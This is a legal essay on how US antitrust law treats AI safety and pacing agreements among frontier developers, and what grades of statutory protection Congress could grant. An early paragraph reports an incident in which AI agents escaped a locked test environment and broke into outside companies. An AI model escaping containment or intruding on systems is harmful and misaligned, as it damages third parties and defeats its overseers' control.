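# Levels of antitrust protection for AI safety agreements: immunity, rule-of-reason review, single damages and fee-shifting

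## Working out who could sue over a safety agreement, and for what

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States it rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, together with the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914, and it applies to companies that build artificial intelligence. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) therefore runs a legal risk when it makes a safety agreement, which is an agreement with its rivals to reduce the risks of their models. The legal risk is small for some safety agreements, such as an exchange of warnings about hackers, and much larger for a pacing agreement, which delays or limits the training or release of models. Congress can reduce the legal risk by statute in several ways, which differ in how much they protect developers and against which plaintiffs.

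Developers could avoid antitrust risk by acting alone, since each company is free to slow its own work. But a lone pause may achieve little. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited Anthropic's admission that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. This is why there is interest in joint action, which raises the antitrust question. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even where the benefit is demonstrable.

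Calls for antitrust protection grew stronger in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons to slow the whole industry. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express).

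### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade among the states. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. A plaintiff therefore has to show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Judges and juries may infer an informal agreement from what the firms told each other and what they did afterwards, but matching behaviour alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible.

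A pending case depends on whether AI companies made an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a proposed class action that four subscribers filed in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026. The subscribers object to the four companies agreeing to slow down, not to any company slowing down by its own decision. Their evidence, as reported, is public: Amodei's essay, the approving replies that leaders of the other three companies posted the same day, and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. It is far from clear that approving of an essay commits a company to anything. Plaintiffs challenging a signed pacing agreement would not face that difficulty.

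Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court has to choose how to judge it. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are unlawful without any proof that they harmed competition. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its analysis of pacing agreements, counts price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions among them, and traces the rule to *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). The plaintiff need not define a market or show that the defendants had power over it, and the defendants cannot defend the agreement by arguing that they had good reasons. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful even though it assumed that the old fees were too low and that the new ones improved representation.

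Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court's version of the test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) requires the plaintiff to first prove substantial harm to competition in a particular market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants must offer a competitive justification, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Safety itself does not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Court refused to consider the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Developers defending a safety agreement under this test therefore have to present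 the safety gain as a benefit to competition, for example by arguing that it gives customers a product they trust enough to buy.

A joint delay is awkward for the developers because it resembles a limit on output. If three sellers agree not to sell a new product for 90 days, they supply none of it during that time, and none of them has to worry that another will launch first. Courts consider quality and pace as well as quantity. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for agreeing, among other things, on when they would install pollution controls, and the companies settled by consent decree. The European Commission brought a similar case against car makers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, puts the fines at about a billion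 dollars.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a court would treat an AI slowdown in the same way. In the Clubic article, John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the developers have hurt their own case by how they described the slowdown, because competition economists look at whether an agreement cuts output before they look at its stated purpose. He thinks they should have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues instead that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe raises output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects it. Under that doctrine, a restraint that would be unlawful on its own gets rule-of-reason review when it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Lawrence's argument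 seems to require such a project, which a delay attached to shared testing has and a bare promise to wait lacks. Holland & Knight draws a similar distinction between a promise to "collectively slow capability development" and joint investment in safety research by firms that each keep their own timetable. The law firm doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court had classed as a naked restriction on output.

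No court has ruled on which of the two rules applies. The uncertainty has a large practical effect, because the rule determines how much a plaintiff has to prove, and so how attractive the case is to bring.

### The plaintiffs and their remedies

Five kinds of proceeding are possible, and each has its own legal basis.

| Who brings it | Main legal basis | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, criminal case | Sherman Act, section 1 | Fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual; up to 10 years in prison |
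| Justice Department, civil case | Sherman Act, section 4; Clayton Act, section 4A | An injunction; treble damages for the federal government's own losses |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act, section 5 | An order to stop the conduct; civil penalties for breach of the order |
| State attorney general | Clayton Act, sections 4, 4C and 16; state antitrust law | An injunction; treble damages for residents and for the state's own purchases; whatever state law adds |
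| Private party | Clayton Act, sections 4 and 16 | Treble damages; an injunction; legal fees |

An injunction is a court order to stop or undo conduct. Treble damages are three times the plaintiff's proven loss. The Clayton Act makes them the normal award, and a judge who finds liability cannot award less just because the defendants meant well.

Criminal prosecution by the Justice Department is the most frightening item in the table, but it is probably also the least likely to matter. Prosecutors reserve it for conduct that falls plainly under the per se rule, usually secret price fixing or bid rigging, and they must prove criminal intent beyond reasonable doubt. An agreement that developers announce publicly, for a safety purpose, looks very different. Still, the section of the statute that makes price fixing a felony would also cover a joint delay, so an executive who signs such an agreement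 relies on prosecutors' restraint. The Department is more likely to bring a civil suit for an injunction. It can also claim damages where the government itself overpaid, which matters for companies that sell their models to federal agencies.

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition", a phrase that covers everything section 1 of the Sherman Act does and somewhat more. The Commission can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. It cannot bring criminal charges, and since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) it cannot use its injunction power to get money back for consumers. Private parties cannot sue under section 5. The Clayton Act's definition of "the antitrust laws" leaves section 5 out, so a bill that borrowed that definition unchanged would leave the Commission free to act against conduct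 the bill was meant to protect.

The heads of the two agencies have expressed somewhat different attitudes. The Indian Express reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' commentary, reports that he suggested existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Neither official's remarks bind his successor. A damages suit can be filed up to four years after the injury, and the government can seek an injunction against a continuing agreement at any time, so an agreement that one administration tolerates may be challenged under the next.

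A state counts as a "person" under the Clayton Act, so its attorney general can ask a federal court for an injunction or for treble damages on the state's own purchases, as any customer could. Since 1976, attorneys general have also been able to bring parens patriae suits, which seek treble damages for losses suffered by the state's residents. These suits cover only natural persons, so a company in Ohio that pays a developer for access to a model would need to bring its own case.

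Most states also have their own antitrust statutes, many of them modelled on the Sherman Act, and some reach further than federal law in important respects. The main difference concerns indirect purchasers. In *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), the Supreme Court limited federal damages, with few exceptions, to those who bought directly from the wrongdoer. For example, if an accounting firm buys software that a vendor built on a frontier developer's model, the firm cannot recover federal damages from the developer. California and many other states allow such a claim, and in *California v. ARC America* (1989) the Court held that federal antitrust law does not displace those state statutes. Any protection meant to cover state claims will therefore need to say explicitly that it preempts, or displaces, state law.

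Private parties bring most antitrust cases, and they don't need an official's permission to sue. A plaintiff who wants damages must show an injury to "business or property", and the Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that an overcharged consumer has suffered one. The injury must also result from a loss of competition. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling-alley owners complained that a merger had kept struggling rivals in business, and the Court refused them damages because they had been hurt by more competition. A winning plaintiff recovers reasonable legal fees from the defendants, but a winning defendant ordinarily has to pay its own lawyers. In class actions, the plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the recovery, so the named plaintiffs risk little of their own money.

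The subscribers' suit of September 2026 fits this pattern. Its four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and seek to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. As Huamani reported it, their theory is that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition. This loss is unusual and hard to measure. In a price-fixing case, an economist can compare the price customers paid with the price they would have paid. Here the plaintiffs would have to estimate the value of a model that the companies did not release, or released later, and then show that the agreement caused the delay, even though each company also had its own reasons to slow down. They may well fail, but they had four companies in federal court six days after the essay appeared, and leaving the case takes time. On November 16 a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate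 itself from the case, the legal news service Law360 reported (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

SpaceXAI had good reason to want out, because liability under section 1 is joint and several. Each participant in an unlawful agreement owes the whole of the trebled damages, including the part that arises from its rivals' sales. Antitrust defendants also have no right of contribution, which in many other areas of law lets a defendant who has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a customer had sued Texas Industries, a concrete maker, for fixing prices, and the company tried to bring in other concrete makers that had allegedly taken part so that they would share any judgment. The Supreme Court held that neither the antitrust statutes nor judge-made federal law allowed this,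 and that Congress would have to create the right.

Under this rule, plaintiffs can choose which defendants to collect from. They can settle early with one for a small sum and pursue the others for nearly all of the rest. Each settlement leaves fewer defendants to cover what remains, which gives them more reason to settle. A small developer that joins a safety agreement with two much larger ones could face damages based on the larger companies' revenue, and those damages may exceed its own worth. That is an odd result for safety agreements, which work better the more developers join. Because *Texas Industries* left the matter to Congress, a statute on safety agreements could allow contribution among defendants, or limit each developer's liability to the losses of its own customers, without changing any other rule.

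### Three agreements

The effect of a protection depends on what the developers have agreed to do, and three hypothetical agreements cover most of the possibilities. Each is between the same three frontier developers, which compete for the same customers.

Under agreement A, the three developers send each other threat reports and the results of dangerous-capability tests. A threat report might describe an attempt to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a customer's attempt to use a model to design a pathogen. A dangerous-capability test might measure whether a model can break into a computer system without human help. Each developer decides for itself how to use what it learns.

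Agreement B adds a common set of tests, which the three write together and run on every new model. If a model scores above an agreed threshold, its developer will not release it until specified safeguards are in place. Each developer decides how quickly to add them. According to Holland & Knight's summary, Amodei's proposal similarly requires a model that shows a given capability to pass given alignment checks before its developer goes further.

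Agreement C is a pacing agreement. Whenever a model scores above the threshold in agreement B, its developer holds it back for 90 days, even if the safeguards are ready in the first week. The three companies chose the period together. This is a mild form of pacing. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also had in mind limits on training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, any of which would interfere more with how the companies compete.

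Different people have reason to sue over each agreement. Agreement A is the safest. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that a similar practice, properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the Mondaq commentary, that statement is a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities but probably doesn't settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Agreement A also goes a little beyond the statement. A rival can learn from test results for an unreleased model roughly how good the model is and perhaps how soon it will come out, and competitors who know that about each other have less reason to hurry.

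Agreement B adds developers outside the group to the possible plaintiffs. If large customers or insurers come to demand the protocol, those developers will have to pass a test that their competitors designed. The newsletter aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, observed that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. The Indian Express quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objecting to rules for AI "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". But a separate Lawfare essay lists joint development of standardized evaluations, and testing of one another's models, among the forms of cooperation that could improve the detection of dangerous behaviour. Under the rule of reason, a court would have to weigh that possible benefit against the influence that members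 gain over their competitors.

The likely plaintiffs against agreement C are customers, and the attorneys general who can sue for them. An outside developer has little reason to sue, because it competes against older models for 90 days, and under *Brunswick* a company that gains from a restraint on its rivals cannot recover damages for it. The loss falls on people and businesses that would have bought the new model. Class actions and parens patriae suits exist for losses like these, which may be small for each buyer but are spread across very many.

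These agreements help clarify much of the public argument over whether developers need protection. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Antitrust experts cited by The Indian Express thought that existing doctrines already allow coordination to prevent catastrophic risk. They are probably right if the subject is agreement A, but the most anyone can offer for agreement C is Lawrence's argument about ancillary restraints, which no court has applied to a delay of this kind.

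### Grades of protection and legal certainty

Congress can give such agreements more protection or less. From the strongest grade to the weakest:

- Full immunity, under which the antitrust laws do not apply to the conduct, whoever sues.
- A conditional exemption, under which the conduct is no violation if it meets stated conditions. The statute may make this an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would give developers a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain AI risks.
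- Guaranteed rule-of-reason review, under which no court may apply the per se rule.
- Lower damages. A statute that detrebles leaves the plaintiff with single damages, the proven loss only, and a stronger version allows no damages at all.
- Fee-shifting, a rule that makes one side pay the other side's legal fees.

A statute can combine several of these levels of protection, and Congress can decide which level to grant separately from which conduct to cover. Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" was about conduct, since he wanted protection for certain conversations. By October the requests were broader. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Regulators could not have granted all of that by themselves, because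 neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has a general power to waive the claims of states and private parties. Congress could also set the pace itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes speed limits on AI development. A section 1 claim requires an agreement, and a developer that slows down because a statute orders it to has not made one with its rivals.

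Developers want any of these grades of protection to give them legal certainty, meaning that a firm can reliably know before it acts that it will not be held liable or put through a long suit. A grade that sounds strong can provide less certainty than a modest one. Three questions help show how much certainty a grade provides.

The forms of protection differ in whom they bind. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue does not bind states or subscribers, so the subscribers' case would have gone ahead whatever Woodward told the developers at a meeting. A federal statute can bind every plaintiff in American courts, but only for the claims it names. If it doesn't mention state law or section 5 of the FTC Act, claims under those laws may still be possible. A federal statute cannot bind the European Commission.

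A firm with immunity for a defined activity knows on the day it signs that it is protected. If protection depends on a standard such as "reasonably necessary", the firm has only its lawyers' opinion that day and learns the answer from a judge years later. Agency guidelines on collaboration between competitors used to reduce some of this uncertainty, partly through safety zones that set out which collaborations the agencies would ordinarily leave alone. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, according to the aicentral newsletter. They opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May with no replacement in place.

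A defendant's first chance to end a suit is a motion to dismiss, on which the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a claim. If the motion fails, discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents and its executives must answer questions under oath. A frontier developer could have to give years of internal messages about unreleased models and safety incidents to opposing lawyers who may also represent its competitors. After discovery, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no important fact is in dispute. If that fails, the case goes to trial. A protection can end a suit on the motion to dismiss if it depends on a question of law, such as whether the conduct falls within a listed activity, but usually not if it depends on facts, such as the parties' purpose or the effect on the market. Under ordinary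 law, a developer that proves those facts at trial still has to pay its own lawyers for the years of litigation.

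## Removing liability altogether: full immunity

Full immunity exempts defined conduct from the antitrust laws, so a judge never considers whether that conduct harmed competition. The exemption can be worded briefly. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from antitrust laws*, which shields agreements between ocean shipping lines, begins "The antitrust laws do not apply to" and then lists the exempt agreements. A drafter who copies this wording still has to decide which laws count as antitrust laws and which conduct to list.

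It is easy to list the wrong laws when drafting an immunity. The Clayton Act's definition of "antitrust laws" leaves out state statutes and section 5 of the FTC Act. The Shipping Act of 1984 created the present immunity for shipping lines. Its own codified definition lists the Sherman, Clayton and FTC Acts but no state law, and the omission later led to years of litigation. In two newer immunities, Congress borrowed the Clayton Act's definition, added section 5, and extended the protection to similar state laws.

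A statute written that way leaves no antitrust plaintiff with a case. The Justice Department can neither prosecute nor sue, even over the government's own purchases, and the FTC cannot issue an order. State attorneys general lose their parens patriae suits and their claims under state law. Private parties can no longer recover treble damages and legal fees or obtain an injunction. Losing the injunction could be serious for agreement C, the joint 90-day delay. If the three developers kept extending the delay after their safeguards were ready, because none wanted to pay for the next training run, customers who could prove this would have no way to stop it. Only Congress could stop it, unless the statute had given someone else the power to intervene.

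### The Shipping Act model

Ocean shipping lines have set rates together since the nineteenth century, in groups called conferences. US law has tolerated this since 1916 under the supervision of a regulator, now the Federal Maritime Commission. Under the U.S. Code, the lines can file agreements to fix rates, pool revenue and "regulate the number and character of voyages between ports". In most other industries, executives who signed such agreements would risk prison. A cap on voyages limits output, so shipping is a closer parallel to an AI pacing agreement than it first appears.

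To gain immunity, the lines file a true copy of their agreement with the Commission, or a full memorandum if they made it orally. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the Commission then has seven days to send a notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and ask interested persons for information. It must reject an agreement that lacks the required contents. Otherwise the agreement takes effect on the 45th day after filing or the 30th day after the notice appears, whichever is later. If the Commission asks the lines for more information, the 45 days run from their answer. The agreement does not need the Commission's approval, and once it takes effect the antitrust laws no longer apply to it.

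Under the Act, lines that act outside a filed agreement also stay immune if they had a reasonable basis to think that the agreement covered their actions. If a court or agency later removes the immunity, the lines remain protected for everything they did before that date.

In exchange, the Commission takes over part of the role of the plaintiffs whose claims are now barred. Under the U.S. Code, it can ask a federal court in Washington to stop an agreement that is likely, by reducing competition, to cause an unreasonable cut in service or an unreasonable rise in cost. The Commission carries the burden of proof, the court may not let anyone else join the case, and an injunction is the only remedy for that kind of harm. Customers can complain to the Commission about other breaches of the Act and recover their losses, or in some cases double that amount, but the U.S. Code does not let them complain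 under the competition standard. A customer who pays more because of a filed agreement therefore gets no money back and depends on the Commission to sue.

Several ocean carriers later pleaded guilty to fixing prices, allocating customers and rigging bids for carrying vehicles, under agreements they had never filed. Their customers sued for damages, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of every claim in *In re Vehicle Carrier Services* (2017). A law firm commentary, K&L Gates' *Appeals Court Resoundingly Affirms Scope and Breadth of Shipping Act Antitrust Exemption* (2017), explains that the Shipping Act bars private Clayton Act suits over any conduct that the Act prohibits, which includes operating under an unfiled agreement. The carriers could therefore be prosecuted for their secret agreements, but their customers could not recover treble damages.

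That is a poor rule for AI. A developer that hides an agreement from its regulator should also lose its protection against customers' claims. Drafters can ensure this by omitting the clause or limiting it to filed agreements.

The court also threw out the customers' state-law claims, although the Justice Department and the Maritime Commission had urged it to let them proceed. According to K&L Gates, the judges declined to presume that state law survived, because international maritime commerce is "uniquely in the federal domain". Sellers of AI models could not rely on the same reasoning, because the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims stand in *ARC America*.

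Agreements B and C, the common tests and the joint delay, could go through a similar procedure. The developers would file the text and wait about six weeks, after which only the agency could challenge the agreement. Agreement A could use the procedure too, because a single filing could cover a standing arrangement to exchange threat reports. The Shipping Act makes agreements public but keeps the supporting documents confidential, which would suit test results that could help an attacker.

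The legal test would need more work. A joint delay always reduces service, so the agency's case would depend on whether the reduction was unreasonable. Congress would have to tell the agency how to weigh the chance that the delay would prevent a catastrophe. It would also have to choose or create that agency and give it staff who can judge whether a delay is necessary or merely convenient for the companies.

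### Immunity without a regulator

Congress has sometimes granted immunity without assigning anyone to oversee the conduct in place of the courts. In a charitable gift annuity, a donor gives money to a charity in return for a fixed income for life. In 1995 Congress allowed charities to agree with each other on the rates they paid. Two years later, in the Charitable Donation Antitrust Immunity Act, it replaced that provision with a much wider one. The codified text protects anyone involved in such annuities from "damages, injunction, penalties, or other relief of any kind" under federal antitrust law or similar state law. It adds a right not to bear "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial", and it applied at once to suits already pending. States had until December 1998 to opt out by statute. The only oversight was a study that the Attorney General had to deliver to Congress within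 27 months.

Drafters should consider copying the 1997 Act's test for coverage. If a charity describes an annuity as a charitable gift annuity in its documents to the donor, or the donor does so in a tax filing, a court must treat it as one unless the Internal Revenue Service has finally ruled otherwise. A defendant can therefore prove that it is covered by producing one of those documents.

The second example is the Match, the program through which U.S. hospitals fill most of their residency posts, the paid training jobs that follow medical school. An algorithm pairs students and hospitals according to their preferences. In *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges*, a case in federal district court in Washington, D.C., residents alleged that hospitals and medical associations had conspired to hold down their pay. In February 2004, the judge ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss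 and let much of the case proceed. That April, Congress gave the Match antitrust immunity as part of a pension bill. The defendants cited the immunity in a new motion, and the judge dismissed the case in August. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006.

The U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024) provides that running or joining a matching program "shall not be unlawful" under federal antitrust law or similar state law. It also bars the use of evidence about the program to support any antitrust claim in federal court. Hospitals still may not agree to fix residents' pay, but residents have to prove such an agreement without showing how the program works, which may be most of their evidence. A similar evidence rule in an AI statute would be dangerous because customers could hardly prove that developers had used a safety protocol's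 meetings to fix prices if judges could not hear about the protocol.

| | Shipping Act | Charitable annuities | Residency match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | Filing, then a waiting period | How the donor or charity described the gift | Taking part in a program that fits the definition |
| State antitrust law | Not mentioned; preempted, according to one appeals court | Covered, unless the state opted out by December 1998 | Covered |
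| Who can still stop the protected conduct | Federal Maritime Commission, through a court | No one | No one |
| What stays outside | Unfiled agreements, as far as prosecutors are concerned | Annuities that the tax authorities disqualify | Agreements to fix residents' pay |

Immunity without a regulator is easier to defend when the conduct is narrow and unlikely to change. A gift annuity, for example, is a simple product, and donors accept a modest return because they mean to give money away. Agreement A comes closest to this because it covers a few kinds of information and leaves each developer free to act on them as it likes. Agreement C is far from it because the value of holding back a model for 90 days depends on what the model can do, which Congress cannot know in advance.

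### How courts read an immunity

Even a complete immunity protects only the conduct it describes, so a plaintiff's best reply is that the defendants did something else. Courts are receptive to this argument because they have long held that exemptions from the antitrust laws should be read narrowly, and they have applied that rule to the insurance industry's exemption.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the "business of insurance" to the extent that state law regulates it. In the 1970s Blue Shield of Texas offered policies under which patients paid $2 for each prescription at a participating pharmacy. Blue Shield reimbursed the pharmacies only for the cost of the drug, so only pharmacies that could cover their other costs with the $2 could afford to take part. Eighteen owners of independent pharmacies in San Antonio sued, alleging price fixing. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v.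 Royal Drug* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the exemption did not cover the pharmacy agreements. The majority held that Congress had exempted the business of insurance, not everything insurers do. It took insurance to mean spreading risk among policyholders, and saw the agreements as a way of buying drugs cheaply.

Blue Shield argued that lower costs made it a more reliable insurer. The Court answered that, by that reasoning, nearly every decision an insurance company makes could qualify. Developers who claim that an agreement makes them safer companies would probably get the same answer.

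Three years later, in *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reading to an insurer that used a panel of ten chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Court considered whether the practice spread risk, was integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and was confined to the insurance industry. The panel met none of these criteria, and the Court confirmed that courts should read express statutory exemptions narrowly. The insurer had won in the trial court only after extensive discovery, and then lost on appeal.

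A defendant that loses an exemption can still win the case. The Court noted in both decisions that conduct outside an exemption may still be lawful, and Blue Shield won in 1984, when an appeals court found no antitrust violation. By then the dispute had lasted most of a decade.

An immunity for "AI safety activities" would lead to the same kind of dispute. Suppose the members of agreement B persuaded the large cloud companies to refuse computing power to any developer that had not run the common tests. The members would say they were enforcing a safety standard. A court following *Pireno* might decide that Congress had protected the testing but not the refusal, because the cloud companies are outside the industry and the refusal hurts the members' rivals. Minimum prices for access to a dangerous model would raise a similar problem. A list of specific activities leaves less room for argument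 than a phrase about purposes, but a list written in 2026 may not fit the agreements that developers need in 2028. The Shipping Act handles this well because each filed agreement describes what is immune.

### The Modernization Commission's advice

The Antitrust Modernization Commission, a 12-member body that Congress set up to review the antitrust laws, found immunities, exemptions and special standards for particular industries "unnecessary" in its *AMC Final Report* (2007). According to the opening remarks at a House Judiciary Committee hearing (2007), the report would require anyone seeking an immunity to demonstrate clearly that it is necessary for a specific social goal that outweighs the benefits of a free market. The members were less united about existing immunities. PropertyCasualty360's *End Insurers Trust Exemption, U.S. Panel Says* (2007) reported that four of the 12 specifically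 called for repeal of the insurance exemption and three others, including the Shipping Act.

The Commission also advised that if a proposal meets that burden, Congress should ask whether a lesser protection would be enough, such as limiting plaintiffs to single damages. Congress should also give any immunity an expiry date so that its supporters have to make their case again.

This advice is useful for safety agreements and supports different results for different agreements. Preventing a catastrophe is surely the kind of goal the Commission had in mind. But the Commission also wanted proof that the conduct would expose firms to liability without immunity. Agreement A might not, in which case immunity would do little more than reassure the developers.

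Agreement C carries a real risk of liability, so the question is whether lesser protections would be enough. Developers that faced only single damages could still lose an injunction suit. An injunction would do them little harm, since it would free them to release their models, but it would harm the public if the judge had underestimated the danger. Full immunity has an advantage over a cap on damages mainly where Congress does not trust generalist judges to decide when a delay should end, and Congress would then need to name someone it trusts more to make that decision.

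### Whether immunity entrenches the leading developers

Opponents of an AI exemption fear that it would protect the companies that ask for it. Ferguson complained, according to The Indian Express, that companies are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The combination matters because heavy regulation raises the cost of entering the market, while immunity lets incumbents agree to compete less hard. With both, they could slow down without much fear that a newcomer would overtake them. Gomez worries that a few aligned companies would write the rules for everyone else. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest players.

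The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the leading developers also have a financial motive for a joint slowdown. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another and mostly lose money, and a slowdown would let them all cut back. This argument does not require anyone to be insincere, since a developer can believe in the danger and still welcome the savings. The piece also compares Amodei's plan for developers to verify one another's safety practices with the published rates of the old railway cartels, which helped members catch anyone who offered a discount. This comparison is weaker, because any agreement needs a way to detect cheating, whether it fixes prices or prevents a disaster.

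Conditions like those in the Shipping Act would partly meet Gomez's objection. Under the Act, a conference must admit, on "reasonable and equal terms", any carrier willing to serve the route, and must let members leave on reasonable notice without penalty. An AI statute could impose the same conditions, so that Cohere could join agreement B and help write the tests. These conditions would not help customers, who are worse off if every developer joins the delay than if three do.

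The Act also preserves some competition by letting any conference member depart from the agreed rate on five days' notice. This safeguard would not work for AI, because any member of agreement C could then release its model on five days' notice, and there would be no pause.

The main protection for customers would therefore have to come from a supervising agency, and supervision of shipping agreements is rather weak. Outsiders can comment before an agreement takes effect, but the Maritime Commission can reject the filing only for defects in its contents. After that, it has to go to court and prove its case alone. It also may not set a fixed term for an agreement. Congress could give an AI agency more power, for example by requiring its approval for each delay, letting outside developers and customers take part in the proceedings, and ending every approval after a fixed period. An agency with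 that much control could also be too friendly to the companies it supervises, and Ferguson's suspicion would then apply to the regulator as well.

### How much certainty immunity gives

Full immunity can bar every antitrust suit in federal and state courts if the statute names section 5 of the FTC Act and state law. Covering state laws "similar to" the antitrust laws still leaves some doubt about which laws count. Plaintiffs often add claims under state consumer protection or unfair competition laws, so a bill should specify whether it covers those too.

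Whether a firm knows it is protected on the day it signs depends on what triggers the immunity. A charity knows at once, because its protection depends on its own paperwork. A shipping line has to wait about 45 days, and then knows it is protected as long as it keeps to the filed text. A developer whose immunity covered "reasonable safety cooperation" would be much less certain which conduct was protected, even though its immunity would be just as complete on paper.

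The same difference determines how early a suit ends. The car carriers won on a motion to dismiss, before discovery, because the only question was what the Shipping Act meant. The insurer in *Pireno* went through discovery first, because its exemption depended on how the chiropractors' panel worked. Defendants in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, but the Supreme Court has recognized an exception for express rights to avoid discovery and trial, like the one in the charitable annuities act. A developer with such a right could ask a higher court to stop the suit while its internal messages were still private.

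## Giving firms a defence they must prove: the conditional exemption

A conditional exemption differs from full immunity in what a defendant has to prove, though the two can be worded almost identically. Under the statute that protects the residency match, running the program "shall not be unlawful". Under an AI bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, certain conduct "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws. A hospital only has to show that it took part in a matching program, which its contract will usually prove. To use the bill's exemption, a developer would have to prove why it acted, and its customers may spend years disputing that reason.

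### When a court reaches the defence

The bill makes its exemption an affirmative defence, so a plaintiff does not have to address it in the complaint. In *Gomez v. Toledo* (1980), a dismissed police agent sued his superintendent, who could escape damages if he had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not have to allege bad faith, because the superintendent had to raise his own good faith as a defence. A customer suing over a joint delay could likewise describe the agreement and the loss and leave the developers to plead safety in their answer. At that stage, a judge could dismiss the case under the exemption only if the complaint itself showed that the exemption applied. Plaintiffs' lawyers can avoid that by alleging that safety was a pretext.

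A defence based on purpose widens discovery. In an ordinary rule-of-reason case, the effect on the market matters most. Here the plaintiff would also want every message in which executives discussed the delay, what it would save, or which competitor they feared. A company that cites its lawyers' advice as evidence of good faith will usually have to hand over that advice too.

The developer could then ask for summary judgment, but because it carries the burden of proof, its evidence must be so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it. Courts hesitate to find evidence of motive that strong. In *Poller v. CBS* (1962), the Supreme Court warned judges to use summary judgment sparingly in complex antitrust cases that depend on motive and intent. Later decisions made it easier for defendants to end weak antitrust cases early, mostly by pointing out gaps in the plaintiff's evidence. The developer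 could not rely on such gaps to establish its purpose, because it must prove that itself. If the motion fails, a jury decides, and the developer normally cannot appeal until the case is over.

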